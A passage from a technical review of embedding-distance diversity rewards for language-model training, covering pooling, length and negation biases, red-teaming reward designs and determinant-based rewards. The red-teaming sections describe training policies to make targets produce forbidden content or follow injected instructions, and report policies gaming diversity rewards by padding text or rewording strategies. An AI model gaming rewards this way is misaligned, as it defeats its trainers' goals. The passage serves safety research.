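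### Pooling and dilution

A transformer embedder produces one vector per token and then has to combine them into a single vector for the text, a step called pooling. Many embedders take the plain average. Others use the vector of a special token, which collects information from the rest of the text with varying weights. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, treat both as a weighted average and model a text of $k$ sentences as the average of $k$ sentence vectors. This is a simplification, since in a real embedder each token's vector already depends on the tokens around it. Let $C_{\text{pair}}$ be the mean cosine distance between the sentences and $C_{\text{mean}}$ the mean distance from the whole text to each of its sentences. Then

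$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}$$

The more a text's sentences differ from each other, the farther the text's vector lies from all of them. With the embedder bge-large, sentences from a collection of scientific abstracts are 0.505 apart on average, so a text made of ten random ones would be about 0.26 from each. The pattern also holds when a real embedder encodes ten sentences as one text. Across five embedders and five collections, the rank correlation between the sentences' distance from each other and their distance from the text was between 0.82 and 0.99.

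For a novelty reward, this means that one sentence counts for little in a long answer and for a lot in a short one. Suppose an answer has $k$ sentences that all point in the same direction, and the policy adds one at a right angle to them. The answer's vector then moves by

$$1 - \frac{k}{\sqrt{k^2+1}}$$

which is 0.106 for two sentences, 0.030 for four and 0.005 for ten. The result is the same whether the extra sentence is a new idea or an irrelevant aside.

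A second theorem concerns whole collections. Averaging each vector with $k$ randomly chosen others lowers the expected mean pairwise distance, and a larger $k$ lowers it more. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Measured with dot products, before any rescaling, the proof gives a reduction of at most $1/n$ of the original distance for $n$ vectors, which is negligible for thousands of sentences. Nearly all the shrinkage comes from the rescaling inside the cosine: an average of unlike vectors is short, and dividing by short lengths pushes the cosine up. If the original vectors have a mean distance of $C$, averages of $m$ randomly chosen ones have a mean distance of roughly

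$$\frac{C}{m-(m-1)\,C}$$

With $C = 0.505$ and $m = 10$, that is 0.093.

To separate length from content, Gao, Xu and colleagues lengthened sentences by repeating each one up to ten times, joining it to the sentences that followed it, or joining it to random sentences from the same collection. The mean pairwise distance fell in every case, least with repetition and most with random sentences. With bge-large on the scientific abstracts, joining random sentences reduced the distance roughly three times as much as repetition did.

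They then searched the lengthened texts for 1,000 of the original sentences. For texts lengthened by repetition, the nearest neighbour was correct at least 98% of the time. For texts made by joining ten sentences, again using bge-large on the abstracts, it was correct 42% of the time when the sentences were consecutive and about 57% when they were random. Joining sentences probably hurts retrieval less than these figures suggest, because each sentence also appears in about nine other joined texts, any of which is a reasonable match.

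Gao, Xu and colleagues attribute these differences to semantic shift, which they define as the sum of distances between consecutive sentences multiplied by the mean distance between all pairs of sentences. Texts with more shift did collapse more, but this is partly by construction, because the measure uses the same embedder's distances and a repeated sentence has zero shift by definition.

Pooling can increase or decrease the distance between embeddings. It draws long texts on mixed subjects towards a common average, which brings unrelated texts closer together. But two identical answers move apart when each gains a different unrelated sentence. In the idealized case above, their distance goes from 0 to $1/(k^2+1)$, or 0.1 for three-sentence answers. Responses to one prompt usually start out close together, so the second effect probably matters more in training.

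### Length

Repeating a text is the cleanest way to test how length affects its embedding, because repetition adds no content. In an example from *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023), the questions "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" have a cosine similarity of 0.06. The similarity rises to 0.42 when repetition makes both questions longer.

In a larger study, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With BGE-base, an embedder built for sentence similarity, the mean cosine between comments rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150. With DeBERTa, a general language model whose token vectors they averaged, it rose from 0.904 to 0.968. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with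 no clear trend. Cutting a comment also removes content, so this test isolates length less strictly than repetition does, but it is closer to what happens when a policy starts writing shorter answers.

Even the direction of the effect can vary between embedders. On answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, similarity again rose with length under DeBERTa, but it was nearly flat under BGE and fell with length up to about 40 words under mpnet. The same reward formula could therefore favour shorter answers with one embedder and longer ones with another.

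Length can account for most of a published finding. Liu had reported that conservative Reddit users' comments became more alike after late 2022, while liberal users' comments changed much less. Liu and Shu later replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which removed the original's topic, date and author. The replacements still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. A similar test would suit novelty training, using responses from the untrained model picked to match the trained model's in length. If these show most of the same rise in distance, length explains most of the rise.

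One obvious correction is to subtract the average vector from every embedding and rescale the remainders to unit length, but this can make the measurement worse. Liu and Shu tried it on stories from an experiment in which AI suggestions had made people's stories more alike. After the correction, all three embedders showed the AI-assisted stories as less alike. Those stories lay close to the average, so the subtraction left small remainders, which the rescaling magnified. A novelty reward that used this correction could therefore reward the most typical answers for noise. Comparing texts only with others of similar length is safer.

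### Position and truncation

Embedders ignore text beyond their length limit, and within the limit they tend to give early text more weight than late text. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless placeholder text into reviews, essays, posts and medical papers, then compared the new vector with the original. The table shows the average cosine when the placeholder made up 20% of the altered text, with embedders grouped by how they encode a token's position.

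| Position encoding | Inserted at the start | Inserted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A separate vector for each position | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotation of the token vectors | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| An attention penalty that grows with distance | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Removing text had a similar effect. Removing the first half of the sentences left the median similarity 10.6% lower than removing the last half did. Early sentences also kept their greater weight after the researchers shuffled the order, so the bias doesn't come only from writers putting important points first.

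Lee and colleagues suspect that the cause is truncation during training, which removes the ends of long texts and so gives embedders more training on early positions, but they didn't train an embedder to test this. Their procedure may also have widened the gap, because they cut off the end of any text that exceeded an embedder's limit. This would have removed some of the inserted text before it could affect the vector.

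### Shared words and names

Embedders also rely on shared words as a sign of shared meaning. *Phrase-BERT* (Wang, Thompson and Iyyer, 2021) trained a small classifier to recognize paraphrases from the vectors of two short phrases. With Sentence-BERT vectors, the classifier was 95.8% accurate on ordinary pairs, in which paraphrases often share words. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% when paraphrases and non-paraphrases had the same amount of word overlap.

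Much larger and newer embedders have a milder form of this weakness. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor, which kept most of the words but changed the meaning. An embedder passed if it placed the sentence and its paraphrase closer together than either was to the distractor. Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a 12-billion-parameter KaLM embedder almost always passed when the distractor named a different person, place or thing. They did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who does what to whom.

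Names also affect the embeddings of fiction. *What is in a name?* (2025) compared three short stories and found that two OpenAI embedders gave higher similarities for shared names than for shared narrative structure (0.826 against 0.755 with the smaller embedder, and 0.808 against 0.741 with the larger). A novelty reward based on such an embedder would be higher for renaming the characters than for changing what happens to them.

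There is less evidence on how formatting, register and language affect embeddings. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of single-word embeddings, reports that only some embedders are sensitive to whitespace. How far a change in formatting, register or language moves an embedding probably depends on the training pairs, because contrastive training teaches an embedder to ignore a difference only if the two texts in a pair often differ in that way.

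One project dropped an embedding-distance score because it responded to word choice and didn't fully capture differences between opinions, though the researchers gave no figures. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* describes a model that considers a question from several roles in turn, such as a professor and a student. To compute the "Role Opinion Diversity Score", the researchers split each response at the word "Wait," which marked a change of role, embedded each opinion and averaged over all pairs. The published formula averages cosines, so a score that rises with diversity would need one minus that average.

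Their replacement averages eight measures of form, including vocabulary variety and variation in sentence length, so it doesn't measure opinions either. To check content, the researchers counted how many different multiple-choice options appeared in a response. Adding the diversity reward to GRPO raised this count from 1.73 to 2.07 on questions about global opinion, but only from 1.32 to 1.41 and from 1.39 to 1.44 on the two other sets. The count needs no embedder, but it works only when the possible answers are known in advance.

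### Negation

Because embeddings rely on shared words, they can also fail in the opposite way, barely moving when the meaning changes. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a software check meant to detect when rewriting an instruction changes its meaning. The check flags a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original falls below 0.60, and it failed to flag 56 rewrites that changed the meaning.

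One rewrite changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it. Its cosine similarity to the original was 0.961, a distance of 0.039. Among 15 rewrites that kept the meaning, the lowest cosine similarity was 0.869, a distance of 0.131. A distance reward would have been over three times as large for that harmless rewording as for the reversal.

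Restating a sentence often moves its embedding more than reversing its meaning, partly because a reversal usually changes only a word or two, while a restatement can replace nearly all the words. Frias compared the two kinds of edit on 20 sentences with nine embedder configurations. In all 180 cases, the restatement moved the vector farther, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. When the edits had equal word overlap, however, the reversal moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Negation therefore does affect embeddings, but in ordinary writing the larger effect of wording hides it. The test sets were small, with ten pairs for each combination of task, meaning and overlap.

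The choice of embedder matters. When both kinds of pair had high overlap, the two best embedders placed a reversal farther away than a paraphrase 79% to 90% of the time. Across the whole test, the configuration in the audited software performed close to chance.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from another embedder, SONAR, in which negation even raises the similarity. Two long sentences that differ only in the words "very well" have a cosine of 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls the general problem "negation blindness" and points to researchers' definition of similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. By that definition, an argument for a policy and an argument against it are similar, although a reader who wanted varied answers would want both.

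### What a cosine value means

The absolute size of a cosine distance is hard to interpret without knowing which embedder produced it. Gao, Xu and colleagues embedded the same scientific abstracts, sentence by sentence, with five embedders. The mean pairwise distance was 0.231 with e5-large, 0.249 with gte-large, 0.505 with bge-large, 0.789 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.865 with all-mpnet-base-v2. Changing the texts had a much smaller effect, with the mean for bge-large ranging from 0.505 to 0.641 across five collections. The embedders perform about equally well in practical use, so a larger distance doesn't indicate a better embedder.

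The contrastive loss given earlier allows this because adding the same constant to every cosine multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore rewards placing a text closer to its partner than to other texts, but it doesn't set the distance between unrelated texts.

Changing the embedder most affects rewards with a fixed cut-off, such as the similarity limit of 0.80 that Mishra and colleagues use. With e5-large, the average pair of sentences from the abstracts has a similarity of 0.77, so a cut-off of 0.80 would probably treat many unrelated strategies as duplicates. A coefficient on a distance bonus also needs retuning for each embedder, because typical distances differ between embedders.

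Some critics go further and question whether cosine measures similarity at all. Liu and Shu review research showing that a few dimensions can dominate the cosine, that it can reflect word frequency, and that it can depend on training choices unrelated to meaning. These findings are a good reason to test each embedder on the texts in question, but some comparisons are still useful. In the content test, embedding distance recovered much of the difference between varied and rephrased sets, even after Tevet and Berant balanced the word overlap.

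### What an optimizer would change first

GRPO can only reinforce differences that appear in its samples, so the easiest way to raise the novelty reward is a change that the policy already makes often and that doesn't lower quality. How far the change moves the embedding may hardly matter, because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. If seven of eight equally good responses are identical, a new greeting that moves the eighth embedding by 0.005 is reinforced as strongly as a new argument that moves it by 0.5. In most real groups, differences in quality and other variation would outweigh such a small shift. A pass-or-fail gate comes closer to the idealized case because it gives every correct answer the same quality score.

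This suggests that wording will change before content, because a language model varies its wording in almost every sample but its method or conclusion much less often. Paraphrase tests on mathematics solutions can check this. In long responses, openings should change more than endings, and in fiction, names should change sooner than plots. Short answers may include more loosely related sentences if these pass the quality gate. Conclusions that contradict the usual answer should stay rare, since reversing a conclusion in similar words adds little reward.

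Response length should drift in whichever direction increases embedding distance. If the embedder behaves as BGE did on the Reddit comments, answers should get shorter. A collapse in response length under a mean-distance reward would fit this prediction.

The comparison set should also affect which features of the text change. Reference distance can reward one fixed habit, such as a new layout, on every prompt, whereas group distance favours features that vary from sample to sample, such as the opening words. With a memory of earlier outputs, the policy has to keep finding new habits as the old ones stop earning reward.

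A held-out embedder is only a partial check on these predictions. Many embedders rely on shared words and are biased towards early text, so a policy that exploits these tendencies in one embedder will often score well on another. Counting distinct answers, methods or plot events avoids this problem if the person or model counting them can ignore the wording.

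## Distance from earlier attempts in automated safety testing

In automated safety testing, often called red teaming, one language model (the policy) writes test prompts for another (the target), and a classifier scores how harmful the target's responses are. If that score is the only reward, the policy soon finds a few prompts that work and repeats them, leaving most of the target's weaknesses undiscovered. The policy needs to keep writing prompts that differ from its earlier ones, so those earlier prompts are the obvious set to compare new prompts against.

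*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) used a reward of this kind to train a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. The model earned more for prompts with a lower average cosine similarity to all the prompts it had written since training began. (The published formula sums the similarities without dividing by their number, but the paper gives the term a range of 0 to 1, which fits an average.) Another term penalized word sequences shared with earlier prompts, and a third rewarded randomness. Each method generated 40,000 or 100,000 prompts, depending on the task, so the set of earlier prompts became very large.

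The resulting prompts were more varied than those from other reinforcement-learning methods and succeeded at least as often. However, the policy had been trained on both measures of variety, word overlap and embedding distance. Adding the word-overlap term alone also raised embedding distance, as one would expect if embedders rely on shared words. Hong and colleagues also tested an earlier reward for variety in the target's responses. It did little to increase the variety of the prompts, because nearly identical prompts can produce different responses.

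### An average that hardly reacts to repetition

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2025) showed that a distance reward averaged over a growing memory barely changes when the policy repeats itself. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 old prompts and the policy finds an outlier at a distance of 0.9 from all of them. The table gives the distance reward for writing the outlier again, by the number of copies already in the memory.

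| Copies in the memory | Mean distance to the whole memory | Mean distance to the ten nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.896 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0 |
| 125 | 0.800 | 0 |

With ten copies of the outlier stored, its average distance to the memory is still 0.89, while its distance to its ten nearest neighbours is 0. If the reward is the average distance, a new prompt at a distance of 0.8 from everything in the memory would earn less than the outlier until the memory held 125 copies of the outlier. With 100,000 old prompts instead of 1,000, it would take 12,500 copies.

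In general, if a prompt has a mean distance of $D$ from $t$ stored prompts, an exact repeat adds one distance of zero to the average, and the reward becomes

$$\frac{t}{t+1}\,D$$

The repeat therefore costs the policy only $D/(t+1)$. Zhao and colleagues derived limits that also cover near-repeats. If a new prompt lies at a small distance $\varepsilon$ from the last one and has about the same distances to everything else, its reward differs from the last one's by an amount $\Delta$, where

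$$\frac{\varepsilon - 2}{t+1} \;\leq\; \Delta \;\leq\; \frac{\varepsilon}{t+1}$$

Both limits approach zero as the memory grows, so a policy that has found a high-scoring outlier loses almost nothing by staying there.

As with group distance, only the average vector of the comparison set matters. After 100,000 prompts that vector hardly moves, so the policy can keep generating prompts whose embeddings point away from it in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues' two-dimensional plots of the embeddings fit this account, since the runs with the average-based reward extended mostly in one direction. But the plots show only the average position at each training step, not how often the policy repeated a prompt.

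### The nearest-neighbour repair

*DiveR-CT* addresses this by averaging over only the $k$ nearest items in the memory, with $k = 16$. The argument for this relies on the assumptions that the policy keeps writing near-copies of an outlier, that the copies are as far from the outlier's old neighbours as the outlier is, and that they are much closer to one another than to those neighbours. Each new copy then replaces the farthest neighbour in the set of 16. After 16 copies, the set contains only copies, and the reward is close to its minimum, however large the memory is.

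The method also changes how the policy balances novelty against success. Hong and colleagues added the classifier's score to the reward with a fixed weight, so a higher score always increased the reward. Zhao and colleagues instead set targets for the average score and for the readability of the prompts, and let training adjust the weights until the policy met them. Unlike with a quality gate, a prompt that fails still receives its full novelty reward, although the failure counts against it separately.

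Because the method combines these changes, its overall lead doesn't show what the nearest neighbours contributed. The ablations in the table help by comparing four versions with similar success rates, each averaged over three training runs. The Vendi Scores are below 1, so they are presumably divided by the number of prompts.

| Version | Success rate | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
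| Earlier reward, average over the whole memory | 0.692 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| New method, average over the whole memory | 0.692 | 0.411 | 0.117 |
| New method, 16 nearest | 0.686 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| New method, single nearest | 0.682 | 0.388 | 0.113 |

Of the 0.039 gain in the Vendi Score, 0.033 came before the switch to nearest neighbours. The remaining 0.006 is smaller than the reported variation of about 0.01 between runs. Averaging over the whole memory gave the highest mean pairwise distance, a measure close to what that version trains on. The nearest-neighbour version did better on both measures of word overlap.

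The repair seems to help more without the adjustable weights. When Zhao and colleagues added it to the earlier method, the Vendi Score rose from 0.083 to 0.102 and the mean distance from 0.355 to 0.387. The two versions' success rates differed somewhat (0.444 and 0.481) because they had also changed the weight on the classifier's score. The derivation is sound, but the experiments show only a modest benefit, perhaps because the policies seldom got stuck on one outlier. The word-overlap penalty, which all these versions kept, would also discourage exact copies.

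None of these measures is independent of training. The reward and the evaluation both used the same small embedder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and the word-overlap measures resemble another term in the reward. Better evidence is that target models given safety training on prompts from the new method resisted three separate collections of test prompts better than models trained on prompts from the earlier method. This supports the method as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of using nearest neighbours.

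In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) reimplemented five methods with a common training algorithm, using GPT-2 as both policy and target. They also found that *DiveR-CT* outperformed the average-based reward and credited its adjustable weights, but the two methods also differ in the distance they use. More usefully, they rescored every prompt against the final memory. Earlier studies had reported novelty scores recorded during training, while the memory was still growing, so early and late prompts were compared against different sets.

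### Separating topic from style

A nearest-neighbour distance still doesn't distinguish a new topic from a new approach to an old topic, and topic affects an embedding much more. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on test prompts with two large embedders and two ways of classifying the approach. Changing only the approach lowered the mean cosine similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing only the topic lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. A plain distance reward would therefore be roughly two to five times as large for a change of topic as for a change of approach.

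Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) handled the two kinds of variety separately in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They used a language model to produce thousands of test goals, some from an existing dataset, which supplied a wide range of topics. The policy then made several attempts at each goal (five during training), each conditioned on the earlier ones. The diversity reward was an attempt's distance from the closest earlier attempt at the same goal. The memory therefore restarts with every goal, much like the per-prompt memories in some training of reasoning models.

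All the attempts in such a memory are supposed to share a topic, so an easy way to gain distance is to drift away from it. To avoid paying for that, Beutel and colleagues removed the topic from the vectors before comparing them:

1. They embedded an example prompt for every goal in the training batch.
2. From these vectors they computed a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions, using a standard procedure called QR decomposition. The space these vectors span is the goal subspace.
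3. They split the vector of each attempt into a part inside the goal subspace and a remainder at right angles to it, and discarded the first part.
4. They computed the cosine distance between the remainders.

If the perpendicular unit vectors are the columns of a matrix $Q$, the remainder of a vector $v$ is

$$v_{\text{style}} = v - QQ^{\top}v$$

and the reward for attempt $T$ is one minus its highest cosine similarity to an earlier remainder.

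A two-dimensional example, with the goal subspace as the horizontal axis, shows the effect. Attempts A and B share a topic but differ in style, while A and C share a style but differ in topic.

| Attempt | Full vector | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.96, 0.28) | (0, 0.28) |
| B | (0.96, −0.28) | (0, −0.28) |
| C | (−0.96, 0.28) | (0, 0.28) |

With the full vectors, the distance is 0.16 between A and B and 1.84 between A and C. With the remainders, it is 2 between A and B and 0 between A and C, so the reward now depends only on the style, not the topic.

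In a plane, only one dimension is left after the removal, so two remainders must point in either the same direction or opposite directions. This project's embedder, text-embedding-ada-002, returns 1,536 numbers per text, so a batch of 64 goals would remove at most 64 dimensions and leave at least 1,472. A batch with more goals than the embedder has dimensions could remove everything.

### What the style reward changed

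Beutel and colleagues tested the reward on two tasks. In the content task, the policy had to make the target produce material that its safety rules forbid. In the instruction task, the policy had to make the target follow irrelevant instructions placed in text the target was reading. The table shows averages over ten attempts per goal and three training runs. "Style distance" is the distance between remainders.

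| Task and reward | Overall distance | Style distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: average-based reward of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Content: no reward for distance from earlier attempts | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Content: distance between full vectors | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Content: distance between remainders | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Instruction: no reward for distance from earlier attempts | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
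| Instruction: distance between full vectors | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Instruction: distance between remainders | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

In both tasks, removing the goal subspace raised style distance by 0.10 to 0.12, left overall distance about the same and lowered the success rate by 0.07. The runs varied a good deal; on the content task, for example, style distance with full vectors was 0.38 ± 0.14. The gain in style distance is also partly circular, because the evaluation used the same projection as the reward.

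In this reimplementation, Beutel and colleagues compared each prompt only with those from the last ten batches, so a growing memory doesn't explain the weak result for the average-based reward. A fixed-size window keeps the average responsive to repetition, but the policy can return to an old prompt once it has left the window. The researchers also read this baseline's prompts, which looked fairly uniform to them despite appearing diverse in the numbers.

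The researchers judged that the style reward changed the text between attempts more than the other rewards did. In their published samples for the instruction task, though, much of the change between early and late attempts is in register, sentence openings and short closing remarks. Such variety of form is close to what a style reward encourages, but the researchers had wanted variety in "style or tactics", and the samples show less variety in tactics.

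The policy also learned to raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, as one would expect from the way embedders pool sentences. Beutel and colleagues responded by multiplying the other parts of the reward by a length penalty.

On the content task, the policy's responses mostly did not address their assigned goals. The safety classifier accepted responses on any forbidden topic, and with the multi-attempt rewards only 3% of attempts achieved the specific goal. The projection removed the assigned topics, but the responses may have been about other topics, so some of the measured style distance on this task could still be a difference in topic.

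### What linear removal can guarantee

The projection is a linear operation, and the theory of such removals gives a precise guarantee only against linear classifiers, which predict a label from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. *LEACE* (2023), a method for erasing a labelled property from vectors, relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every label. To hide the topic from linear classifiers, a projection therefore has to remove every difference between the topics' average vectors. *LEACE* does this while changing the vectors as little as possible.

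The projection that Beutel and colleagues used has no such guarantee, because it removes the directions of the example prompts rather than the differences between the average attempts at each goal. Removing those directions fully removes the differences only if the differences lie within the goal subspace. The projection also removes any style the example prompts share, such as tone or format.

Even perfect linear removal can leave nonlinear traces. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after *LEACE* has made their averages equal. In a similar example, texts on one topic lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and texts on another lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both topics have an average of (0, 0), so no linear classifier can separate them. A text at (1, 0) has a mean cosine distance of 1 from either topic.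 But its nearest-neighbour distance is 0 from a memory of the first topic and 1 from a memory of the second, so a nearest-neighbour reward would still favour changing the topic.

The two repairs therefore don't fit together well. Equal averages make the mean distance insensitive to topic, but that mean doesn't detect repetition. Cosine distance also rescales every remainder to unit length, after which the averages may differ again. Like subtracting the average vector, this rescaling can magnify noise, in this case for attempts that lie almost entirely within the goal subspace.

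Removing topic can also remove style. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied embeddings of photographs and chest X-rays, with one property to keep and another to hide. It proved that when two such yes-or-no properties are correlated, hiding one across the whole collection means that either the vectors lose all linear information about the property to keep, or the hidden property stays linearly detectable among items that share the kept one. The same dilemma applies to test prompts if some styles occur mainly with certain topics. The removal is also guaranteed only for the data used to fit it, as the paper notes, whereas a policy produces new data at every step.

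A style embedder avoids the projection altogether, but its makers then decide what counts as style.

### What later projects adopted

Song and colleagues combine the two repairs. They remove the topic with *LEACE*, rescale the vectors, and reward distance both from the closest sibling and from the nearest items in a memory, if the output passes a quality gate. They compute their main diversity score after removing the topic in a similar way, so it shares the reward's assumptions. Outside safety testing, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards a response for its distance from the closest alternative in its group. Zheng and colleagues turn their nearest-neighbour score into a reward and report much better results than both earlier methods, though on a measure that includes the same score.

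*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) still uses an average, rewarding low mean similarity to a fixed set of reference prompts. Because the set is fixed, the average is not diluted as it would be with a growing memory, but like any distance from a reference set, it cannot discourage repetition. In the main comparison, the added reward increased variety and improved success on unfamiliar tests but slightly reduced it on familiar ones. Training collapsed with some settings, and the researchers could not explain why.

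Other work suggests that a better distance measure may not be enough. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that embedding distance does not necessarily produce variety in the style of a test or the kind of risk it covers, and rewards both kinds of variety directly. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that policies could satisfy the diversity terms of the methods it examined by rewording a few strategies, while their estimated coverage of unseen tests stopped improving during training. It instead rewards strategies that earlier outputs have not covered.

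## Rewarding the volume that a group of answers spans

A determinant detects repetition across a whole group of answers by measuring the volume that their embedding vectors span, whereas nearest-neighbour distance compares a text only with the one closest to it. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) bases a training method on this idea, called Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO).

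### From similarities to volume

For each prompt, DQO samples $k$ responses (four in most experiments) and embeds each one as a vector of length 1. The cosine similarities between these vectors form a table with $k$ rows and $k$ columns, the Gram matrix $L$. Every entry on its diagonal is 1, because each vector has a similarity of 1 to itself. For two responses with similarity $c$, the matrix and its determinant are

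$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det L = 1 - c^2$$

The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram with the two vectors as sides. It equals 1 when the vectors are at a right angle and 0 when they coincide. With three vectors, it is the squared volume of the slanted box they form, and with more vectors, it is the squared volume of the box's higher-dimensional equivalent. If any vector is a linear combination of the others, the box is flat and the determinant is 0.

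*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) uses the same determinant to select a varied set from finished samples, without training the model. According to the paper, the embeddings need a length of 1 because otherwise a vector's length would be confused with the quality of the text.

Two groups of four unit vectors show how volume differs from mean distance. The first group has two pairs of identical vectors, with the pairs at a right angle to each other. In the second group, all four vectors differ and every pair has a cosine of 1/3.

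| Measure | Two pairs of duplicates | Four separate vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| $\det L$ | 0 | 0.593 |
| $\log\det(L+I)$ | 2.20 | 2.63 |

Both groups have a mean pairwise distance of 2/3. In the first, four of the six pairs have a distance of 1 and two have a distance of 0; in the second, all six have a distance of 2/3. The determinant is 0 for the first group because its four vectors span only a plane. The last row shows the version that DQO uses in training, in which the duplicates still earn partial credit.

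Volume also differs from cosine distance in how it treats opposite vectors, which have the largest possible cosine distance, 2, but form a parallelogram with no area. This seldom matters, since answers to the same prompt rarely have opposite embeddings.

### Why DQO adds an identity matrix

DQO maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x, y_i) + \alpha \log\det L$$

minus a penalty for moving away from the model before training. Here $r(x, y_i)$ is the reward model's score for response $y_i$ to prompt $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of diversity. When $\alpha$ equals the weight of the penalty, the best possible distribution has a geometric description. It gives each group of responses a probability proportional to a squared volume, after lengthening each vector according to the response's reward and its probability under the original model. Good answers have long vectors, so a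 group gains volume from both quality and separation.

That description treats the whole group as a single draw. A language model samples each answer without seeing the others, so it can make repeats less likely only by spreading its probability over more answers. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* gets closer to the joint distribution by generating a large pool of answers, then choosing a set from it.

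If two responses are identical, the determinant of $L$ is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. Near-duplicates give very large negative values, which destabilize training. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix $I$ and use $\log\det(L+I)$. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and adding $I$ raises each eigenvalue by 1, so a zero eigenvalue of $L$ no longer makes the whole product zero.

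They prove that the new term lies between 0 and $k$. For unit vectors the range is narrower, from $\log(1+k)$ when all the vectors are identical to $k\log 2$ when they are all at right angles to each other. For four responses, the range is 1.61 to 2.77. The two pairs of duplicates, at 2.20, are therefore about halfway up this range, and the four separate vectors are 88% of the way up.

The identity matrix has a less obvious cost. When all the distances in a group are small, a first-order expansion gives

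$$\log\det(L+I) \approx \log(1+k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{k+1}\,\bar D$$

where $\bar D$ is the mean pairwise distance. For answers that lie close together, as answers to one prompt usually do, the regularized determinant is thus nearly the same reward as the mean distance it was meant to improve on. Suppose the two pairs of duplicates lie only 0.1 apart, and compare them with four separate vectors at a distance of 0.067 from one another. The mean distances are again equal. Measured from the minimum of 1.61, the separate vectors earn only 8% more than the duplicates, whereas in the original example they earned 74% more.

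Adding a smaller multiple of the identity, $\gamma I$, restores some of the difference. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the reward for the separate vectors in the close group is 41% higher than the reward for the duplicates. A suitable value of $\gamma$ therefore depends on the size of the distances, which varies with the embedder and the task.

### What each response earns

In the basic update, all the responses in a group receive the same diversity reward, whether they repeat a sibling or add something new. This is correct on average over many groups but very noisy. DQO instead credits response $i$ with the difference it makes:

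$$\delta_i = \log\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)}$$

$L_{-i}$ is the Gram matrix of the other responses, and the identity matrix that goes with it has one fewer row and column. Because the subtracted term does not depend on response $i$, subtracting it reduces noise in the update without biasing it. Team-GRPO, described earlier, uses the same principle with a different measure of the group.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that $\delta_i$ lies between 0 and $\log(1+k)$, so its ceiling grows slowly with the number of responses. Since each vector has length 1, even tighter limits hold:

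$$\log\!\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right) \leq \delta_i \leq \log 2$$

A response reaches the lower limit when all responses in the group are identical, and the upper limit when its vector is at a right angle to every other vector in the group. With four responses, these limits are 0.22 and 0.69. In the four-vector example, each duplicate earns 0.41 and each separate vector earns 0.63. During training, the researchers divide the reward model's scores by an empirical maximum to put them on a similar scale. With $\alpha = 1$ and four responses, diversity can therefore make up for a difference in scaled quality of at most 0.47.

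The leave-one-out argument assumes that nothing else in the update depends on the group. The researchers used PPO, an older method that compares rewards with a learned estimate, for every task except mathematics, where they used GRPO. If an ordinary GRPO step includes $\delta_i$ in the reward, then part of the error that Gao, Shi and colleagues traced to the group average comes back. In a group of two, $\delta_i$ would cancel out, as group distance does. DQO still increased the variety of wording in mathematics with groups of two, so its implementation may handle $\delta_i$ separately.

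### Recommending a city

In the paper's clearest test of content diversity, models recommend a city to visit and give a reason, so diversity can be measured by counting the different cities, without an embedder. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues compared GRPO without a diversity reward, DQO, and a version of DQO that replaces the determinant with mean pairwise distance. They sampled each trained model 100 times.

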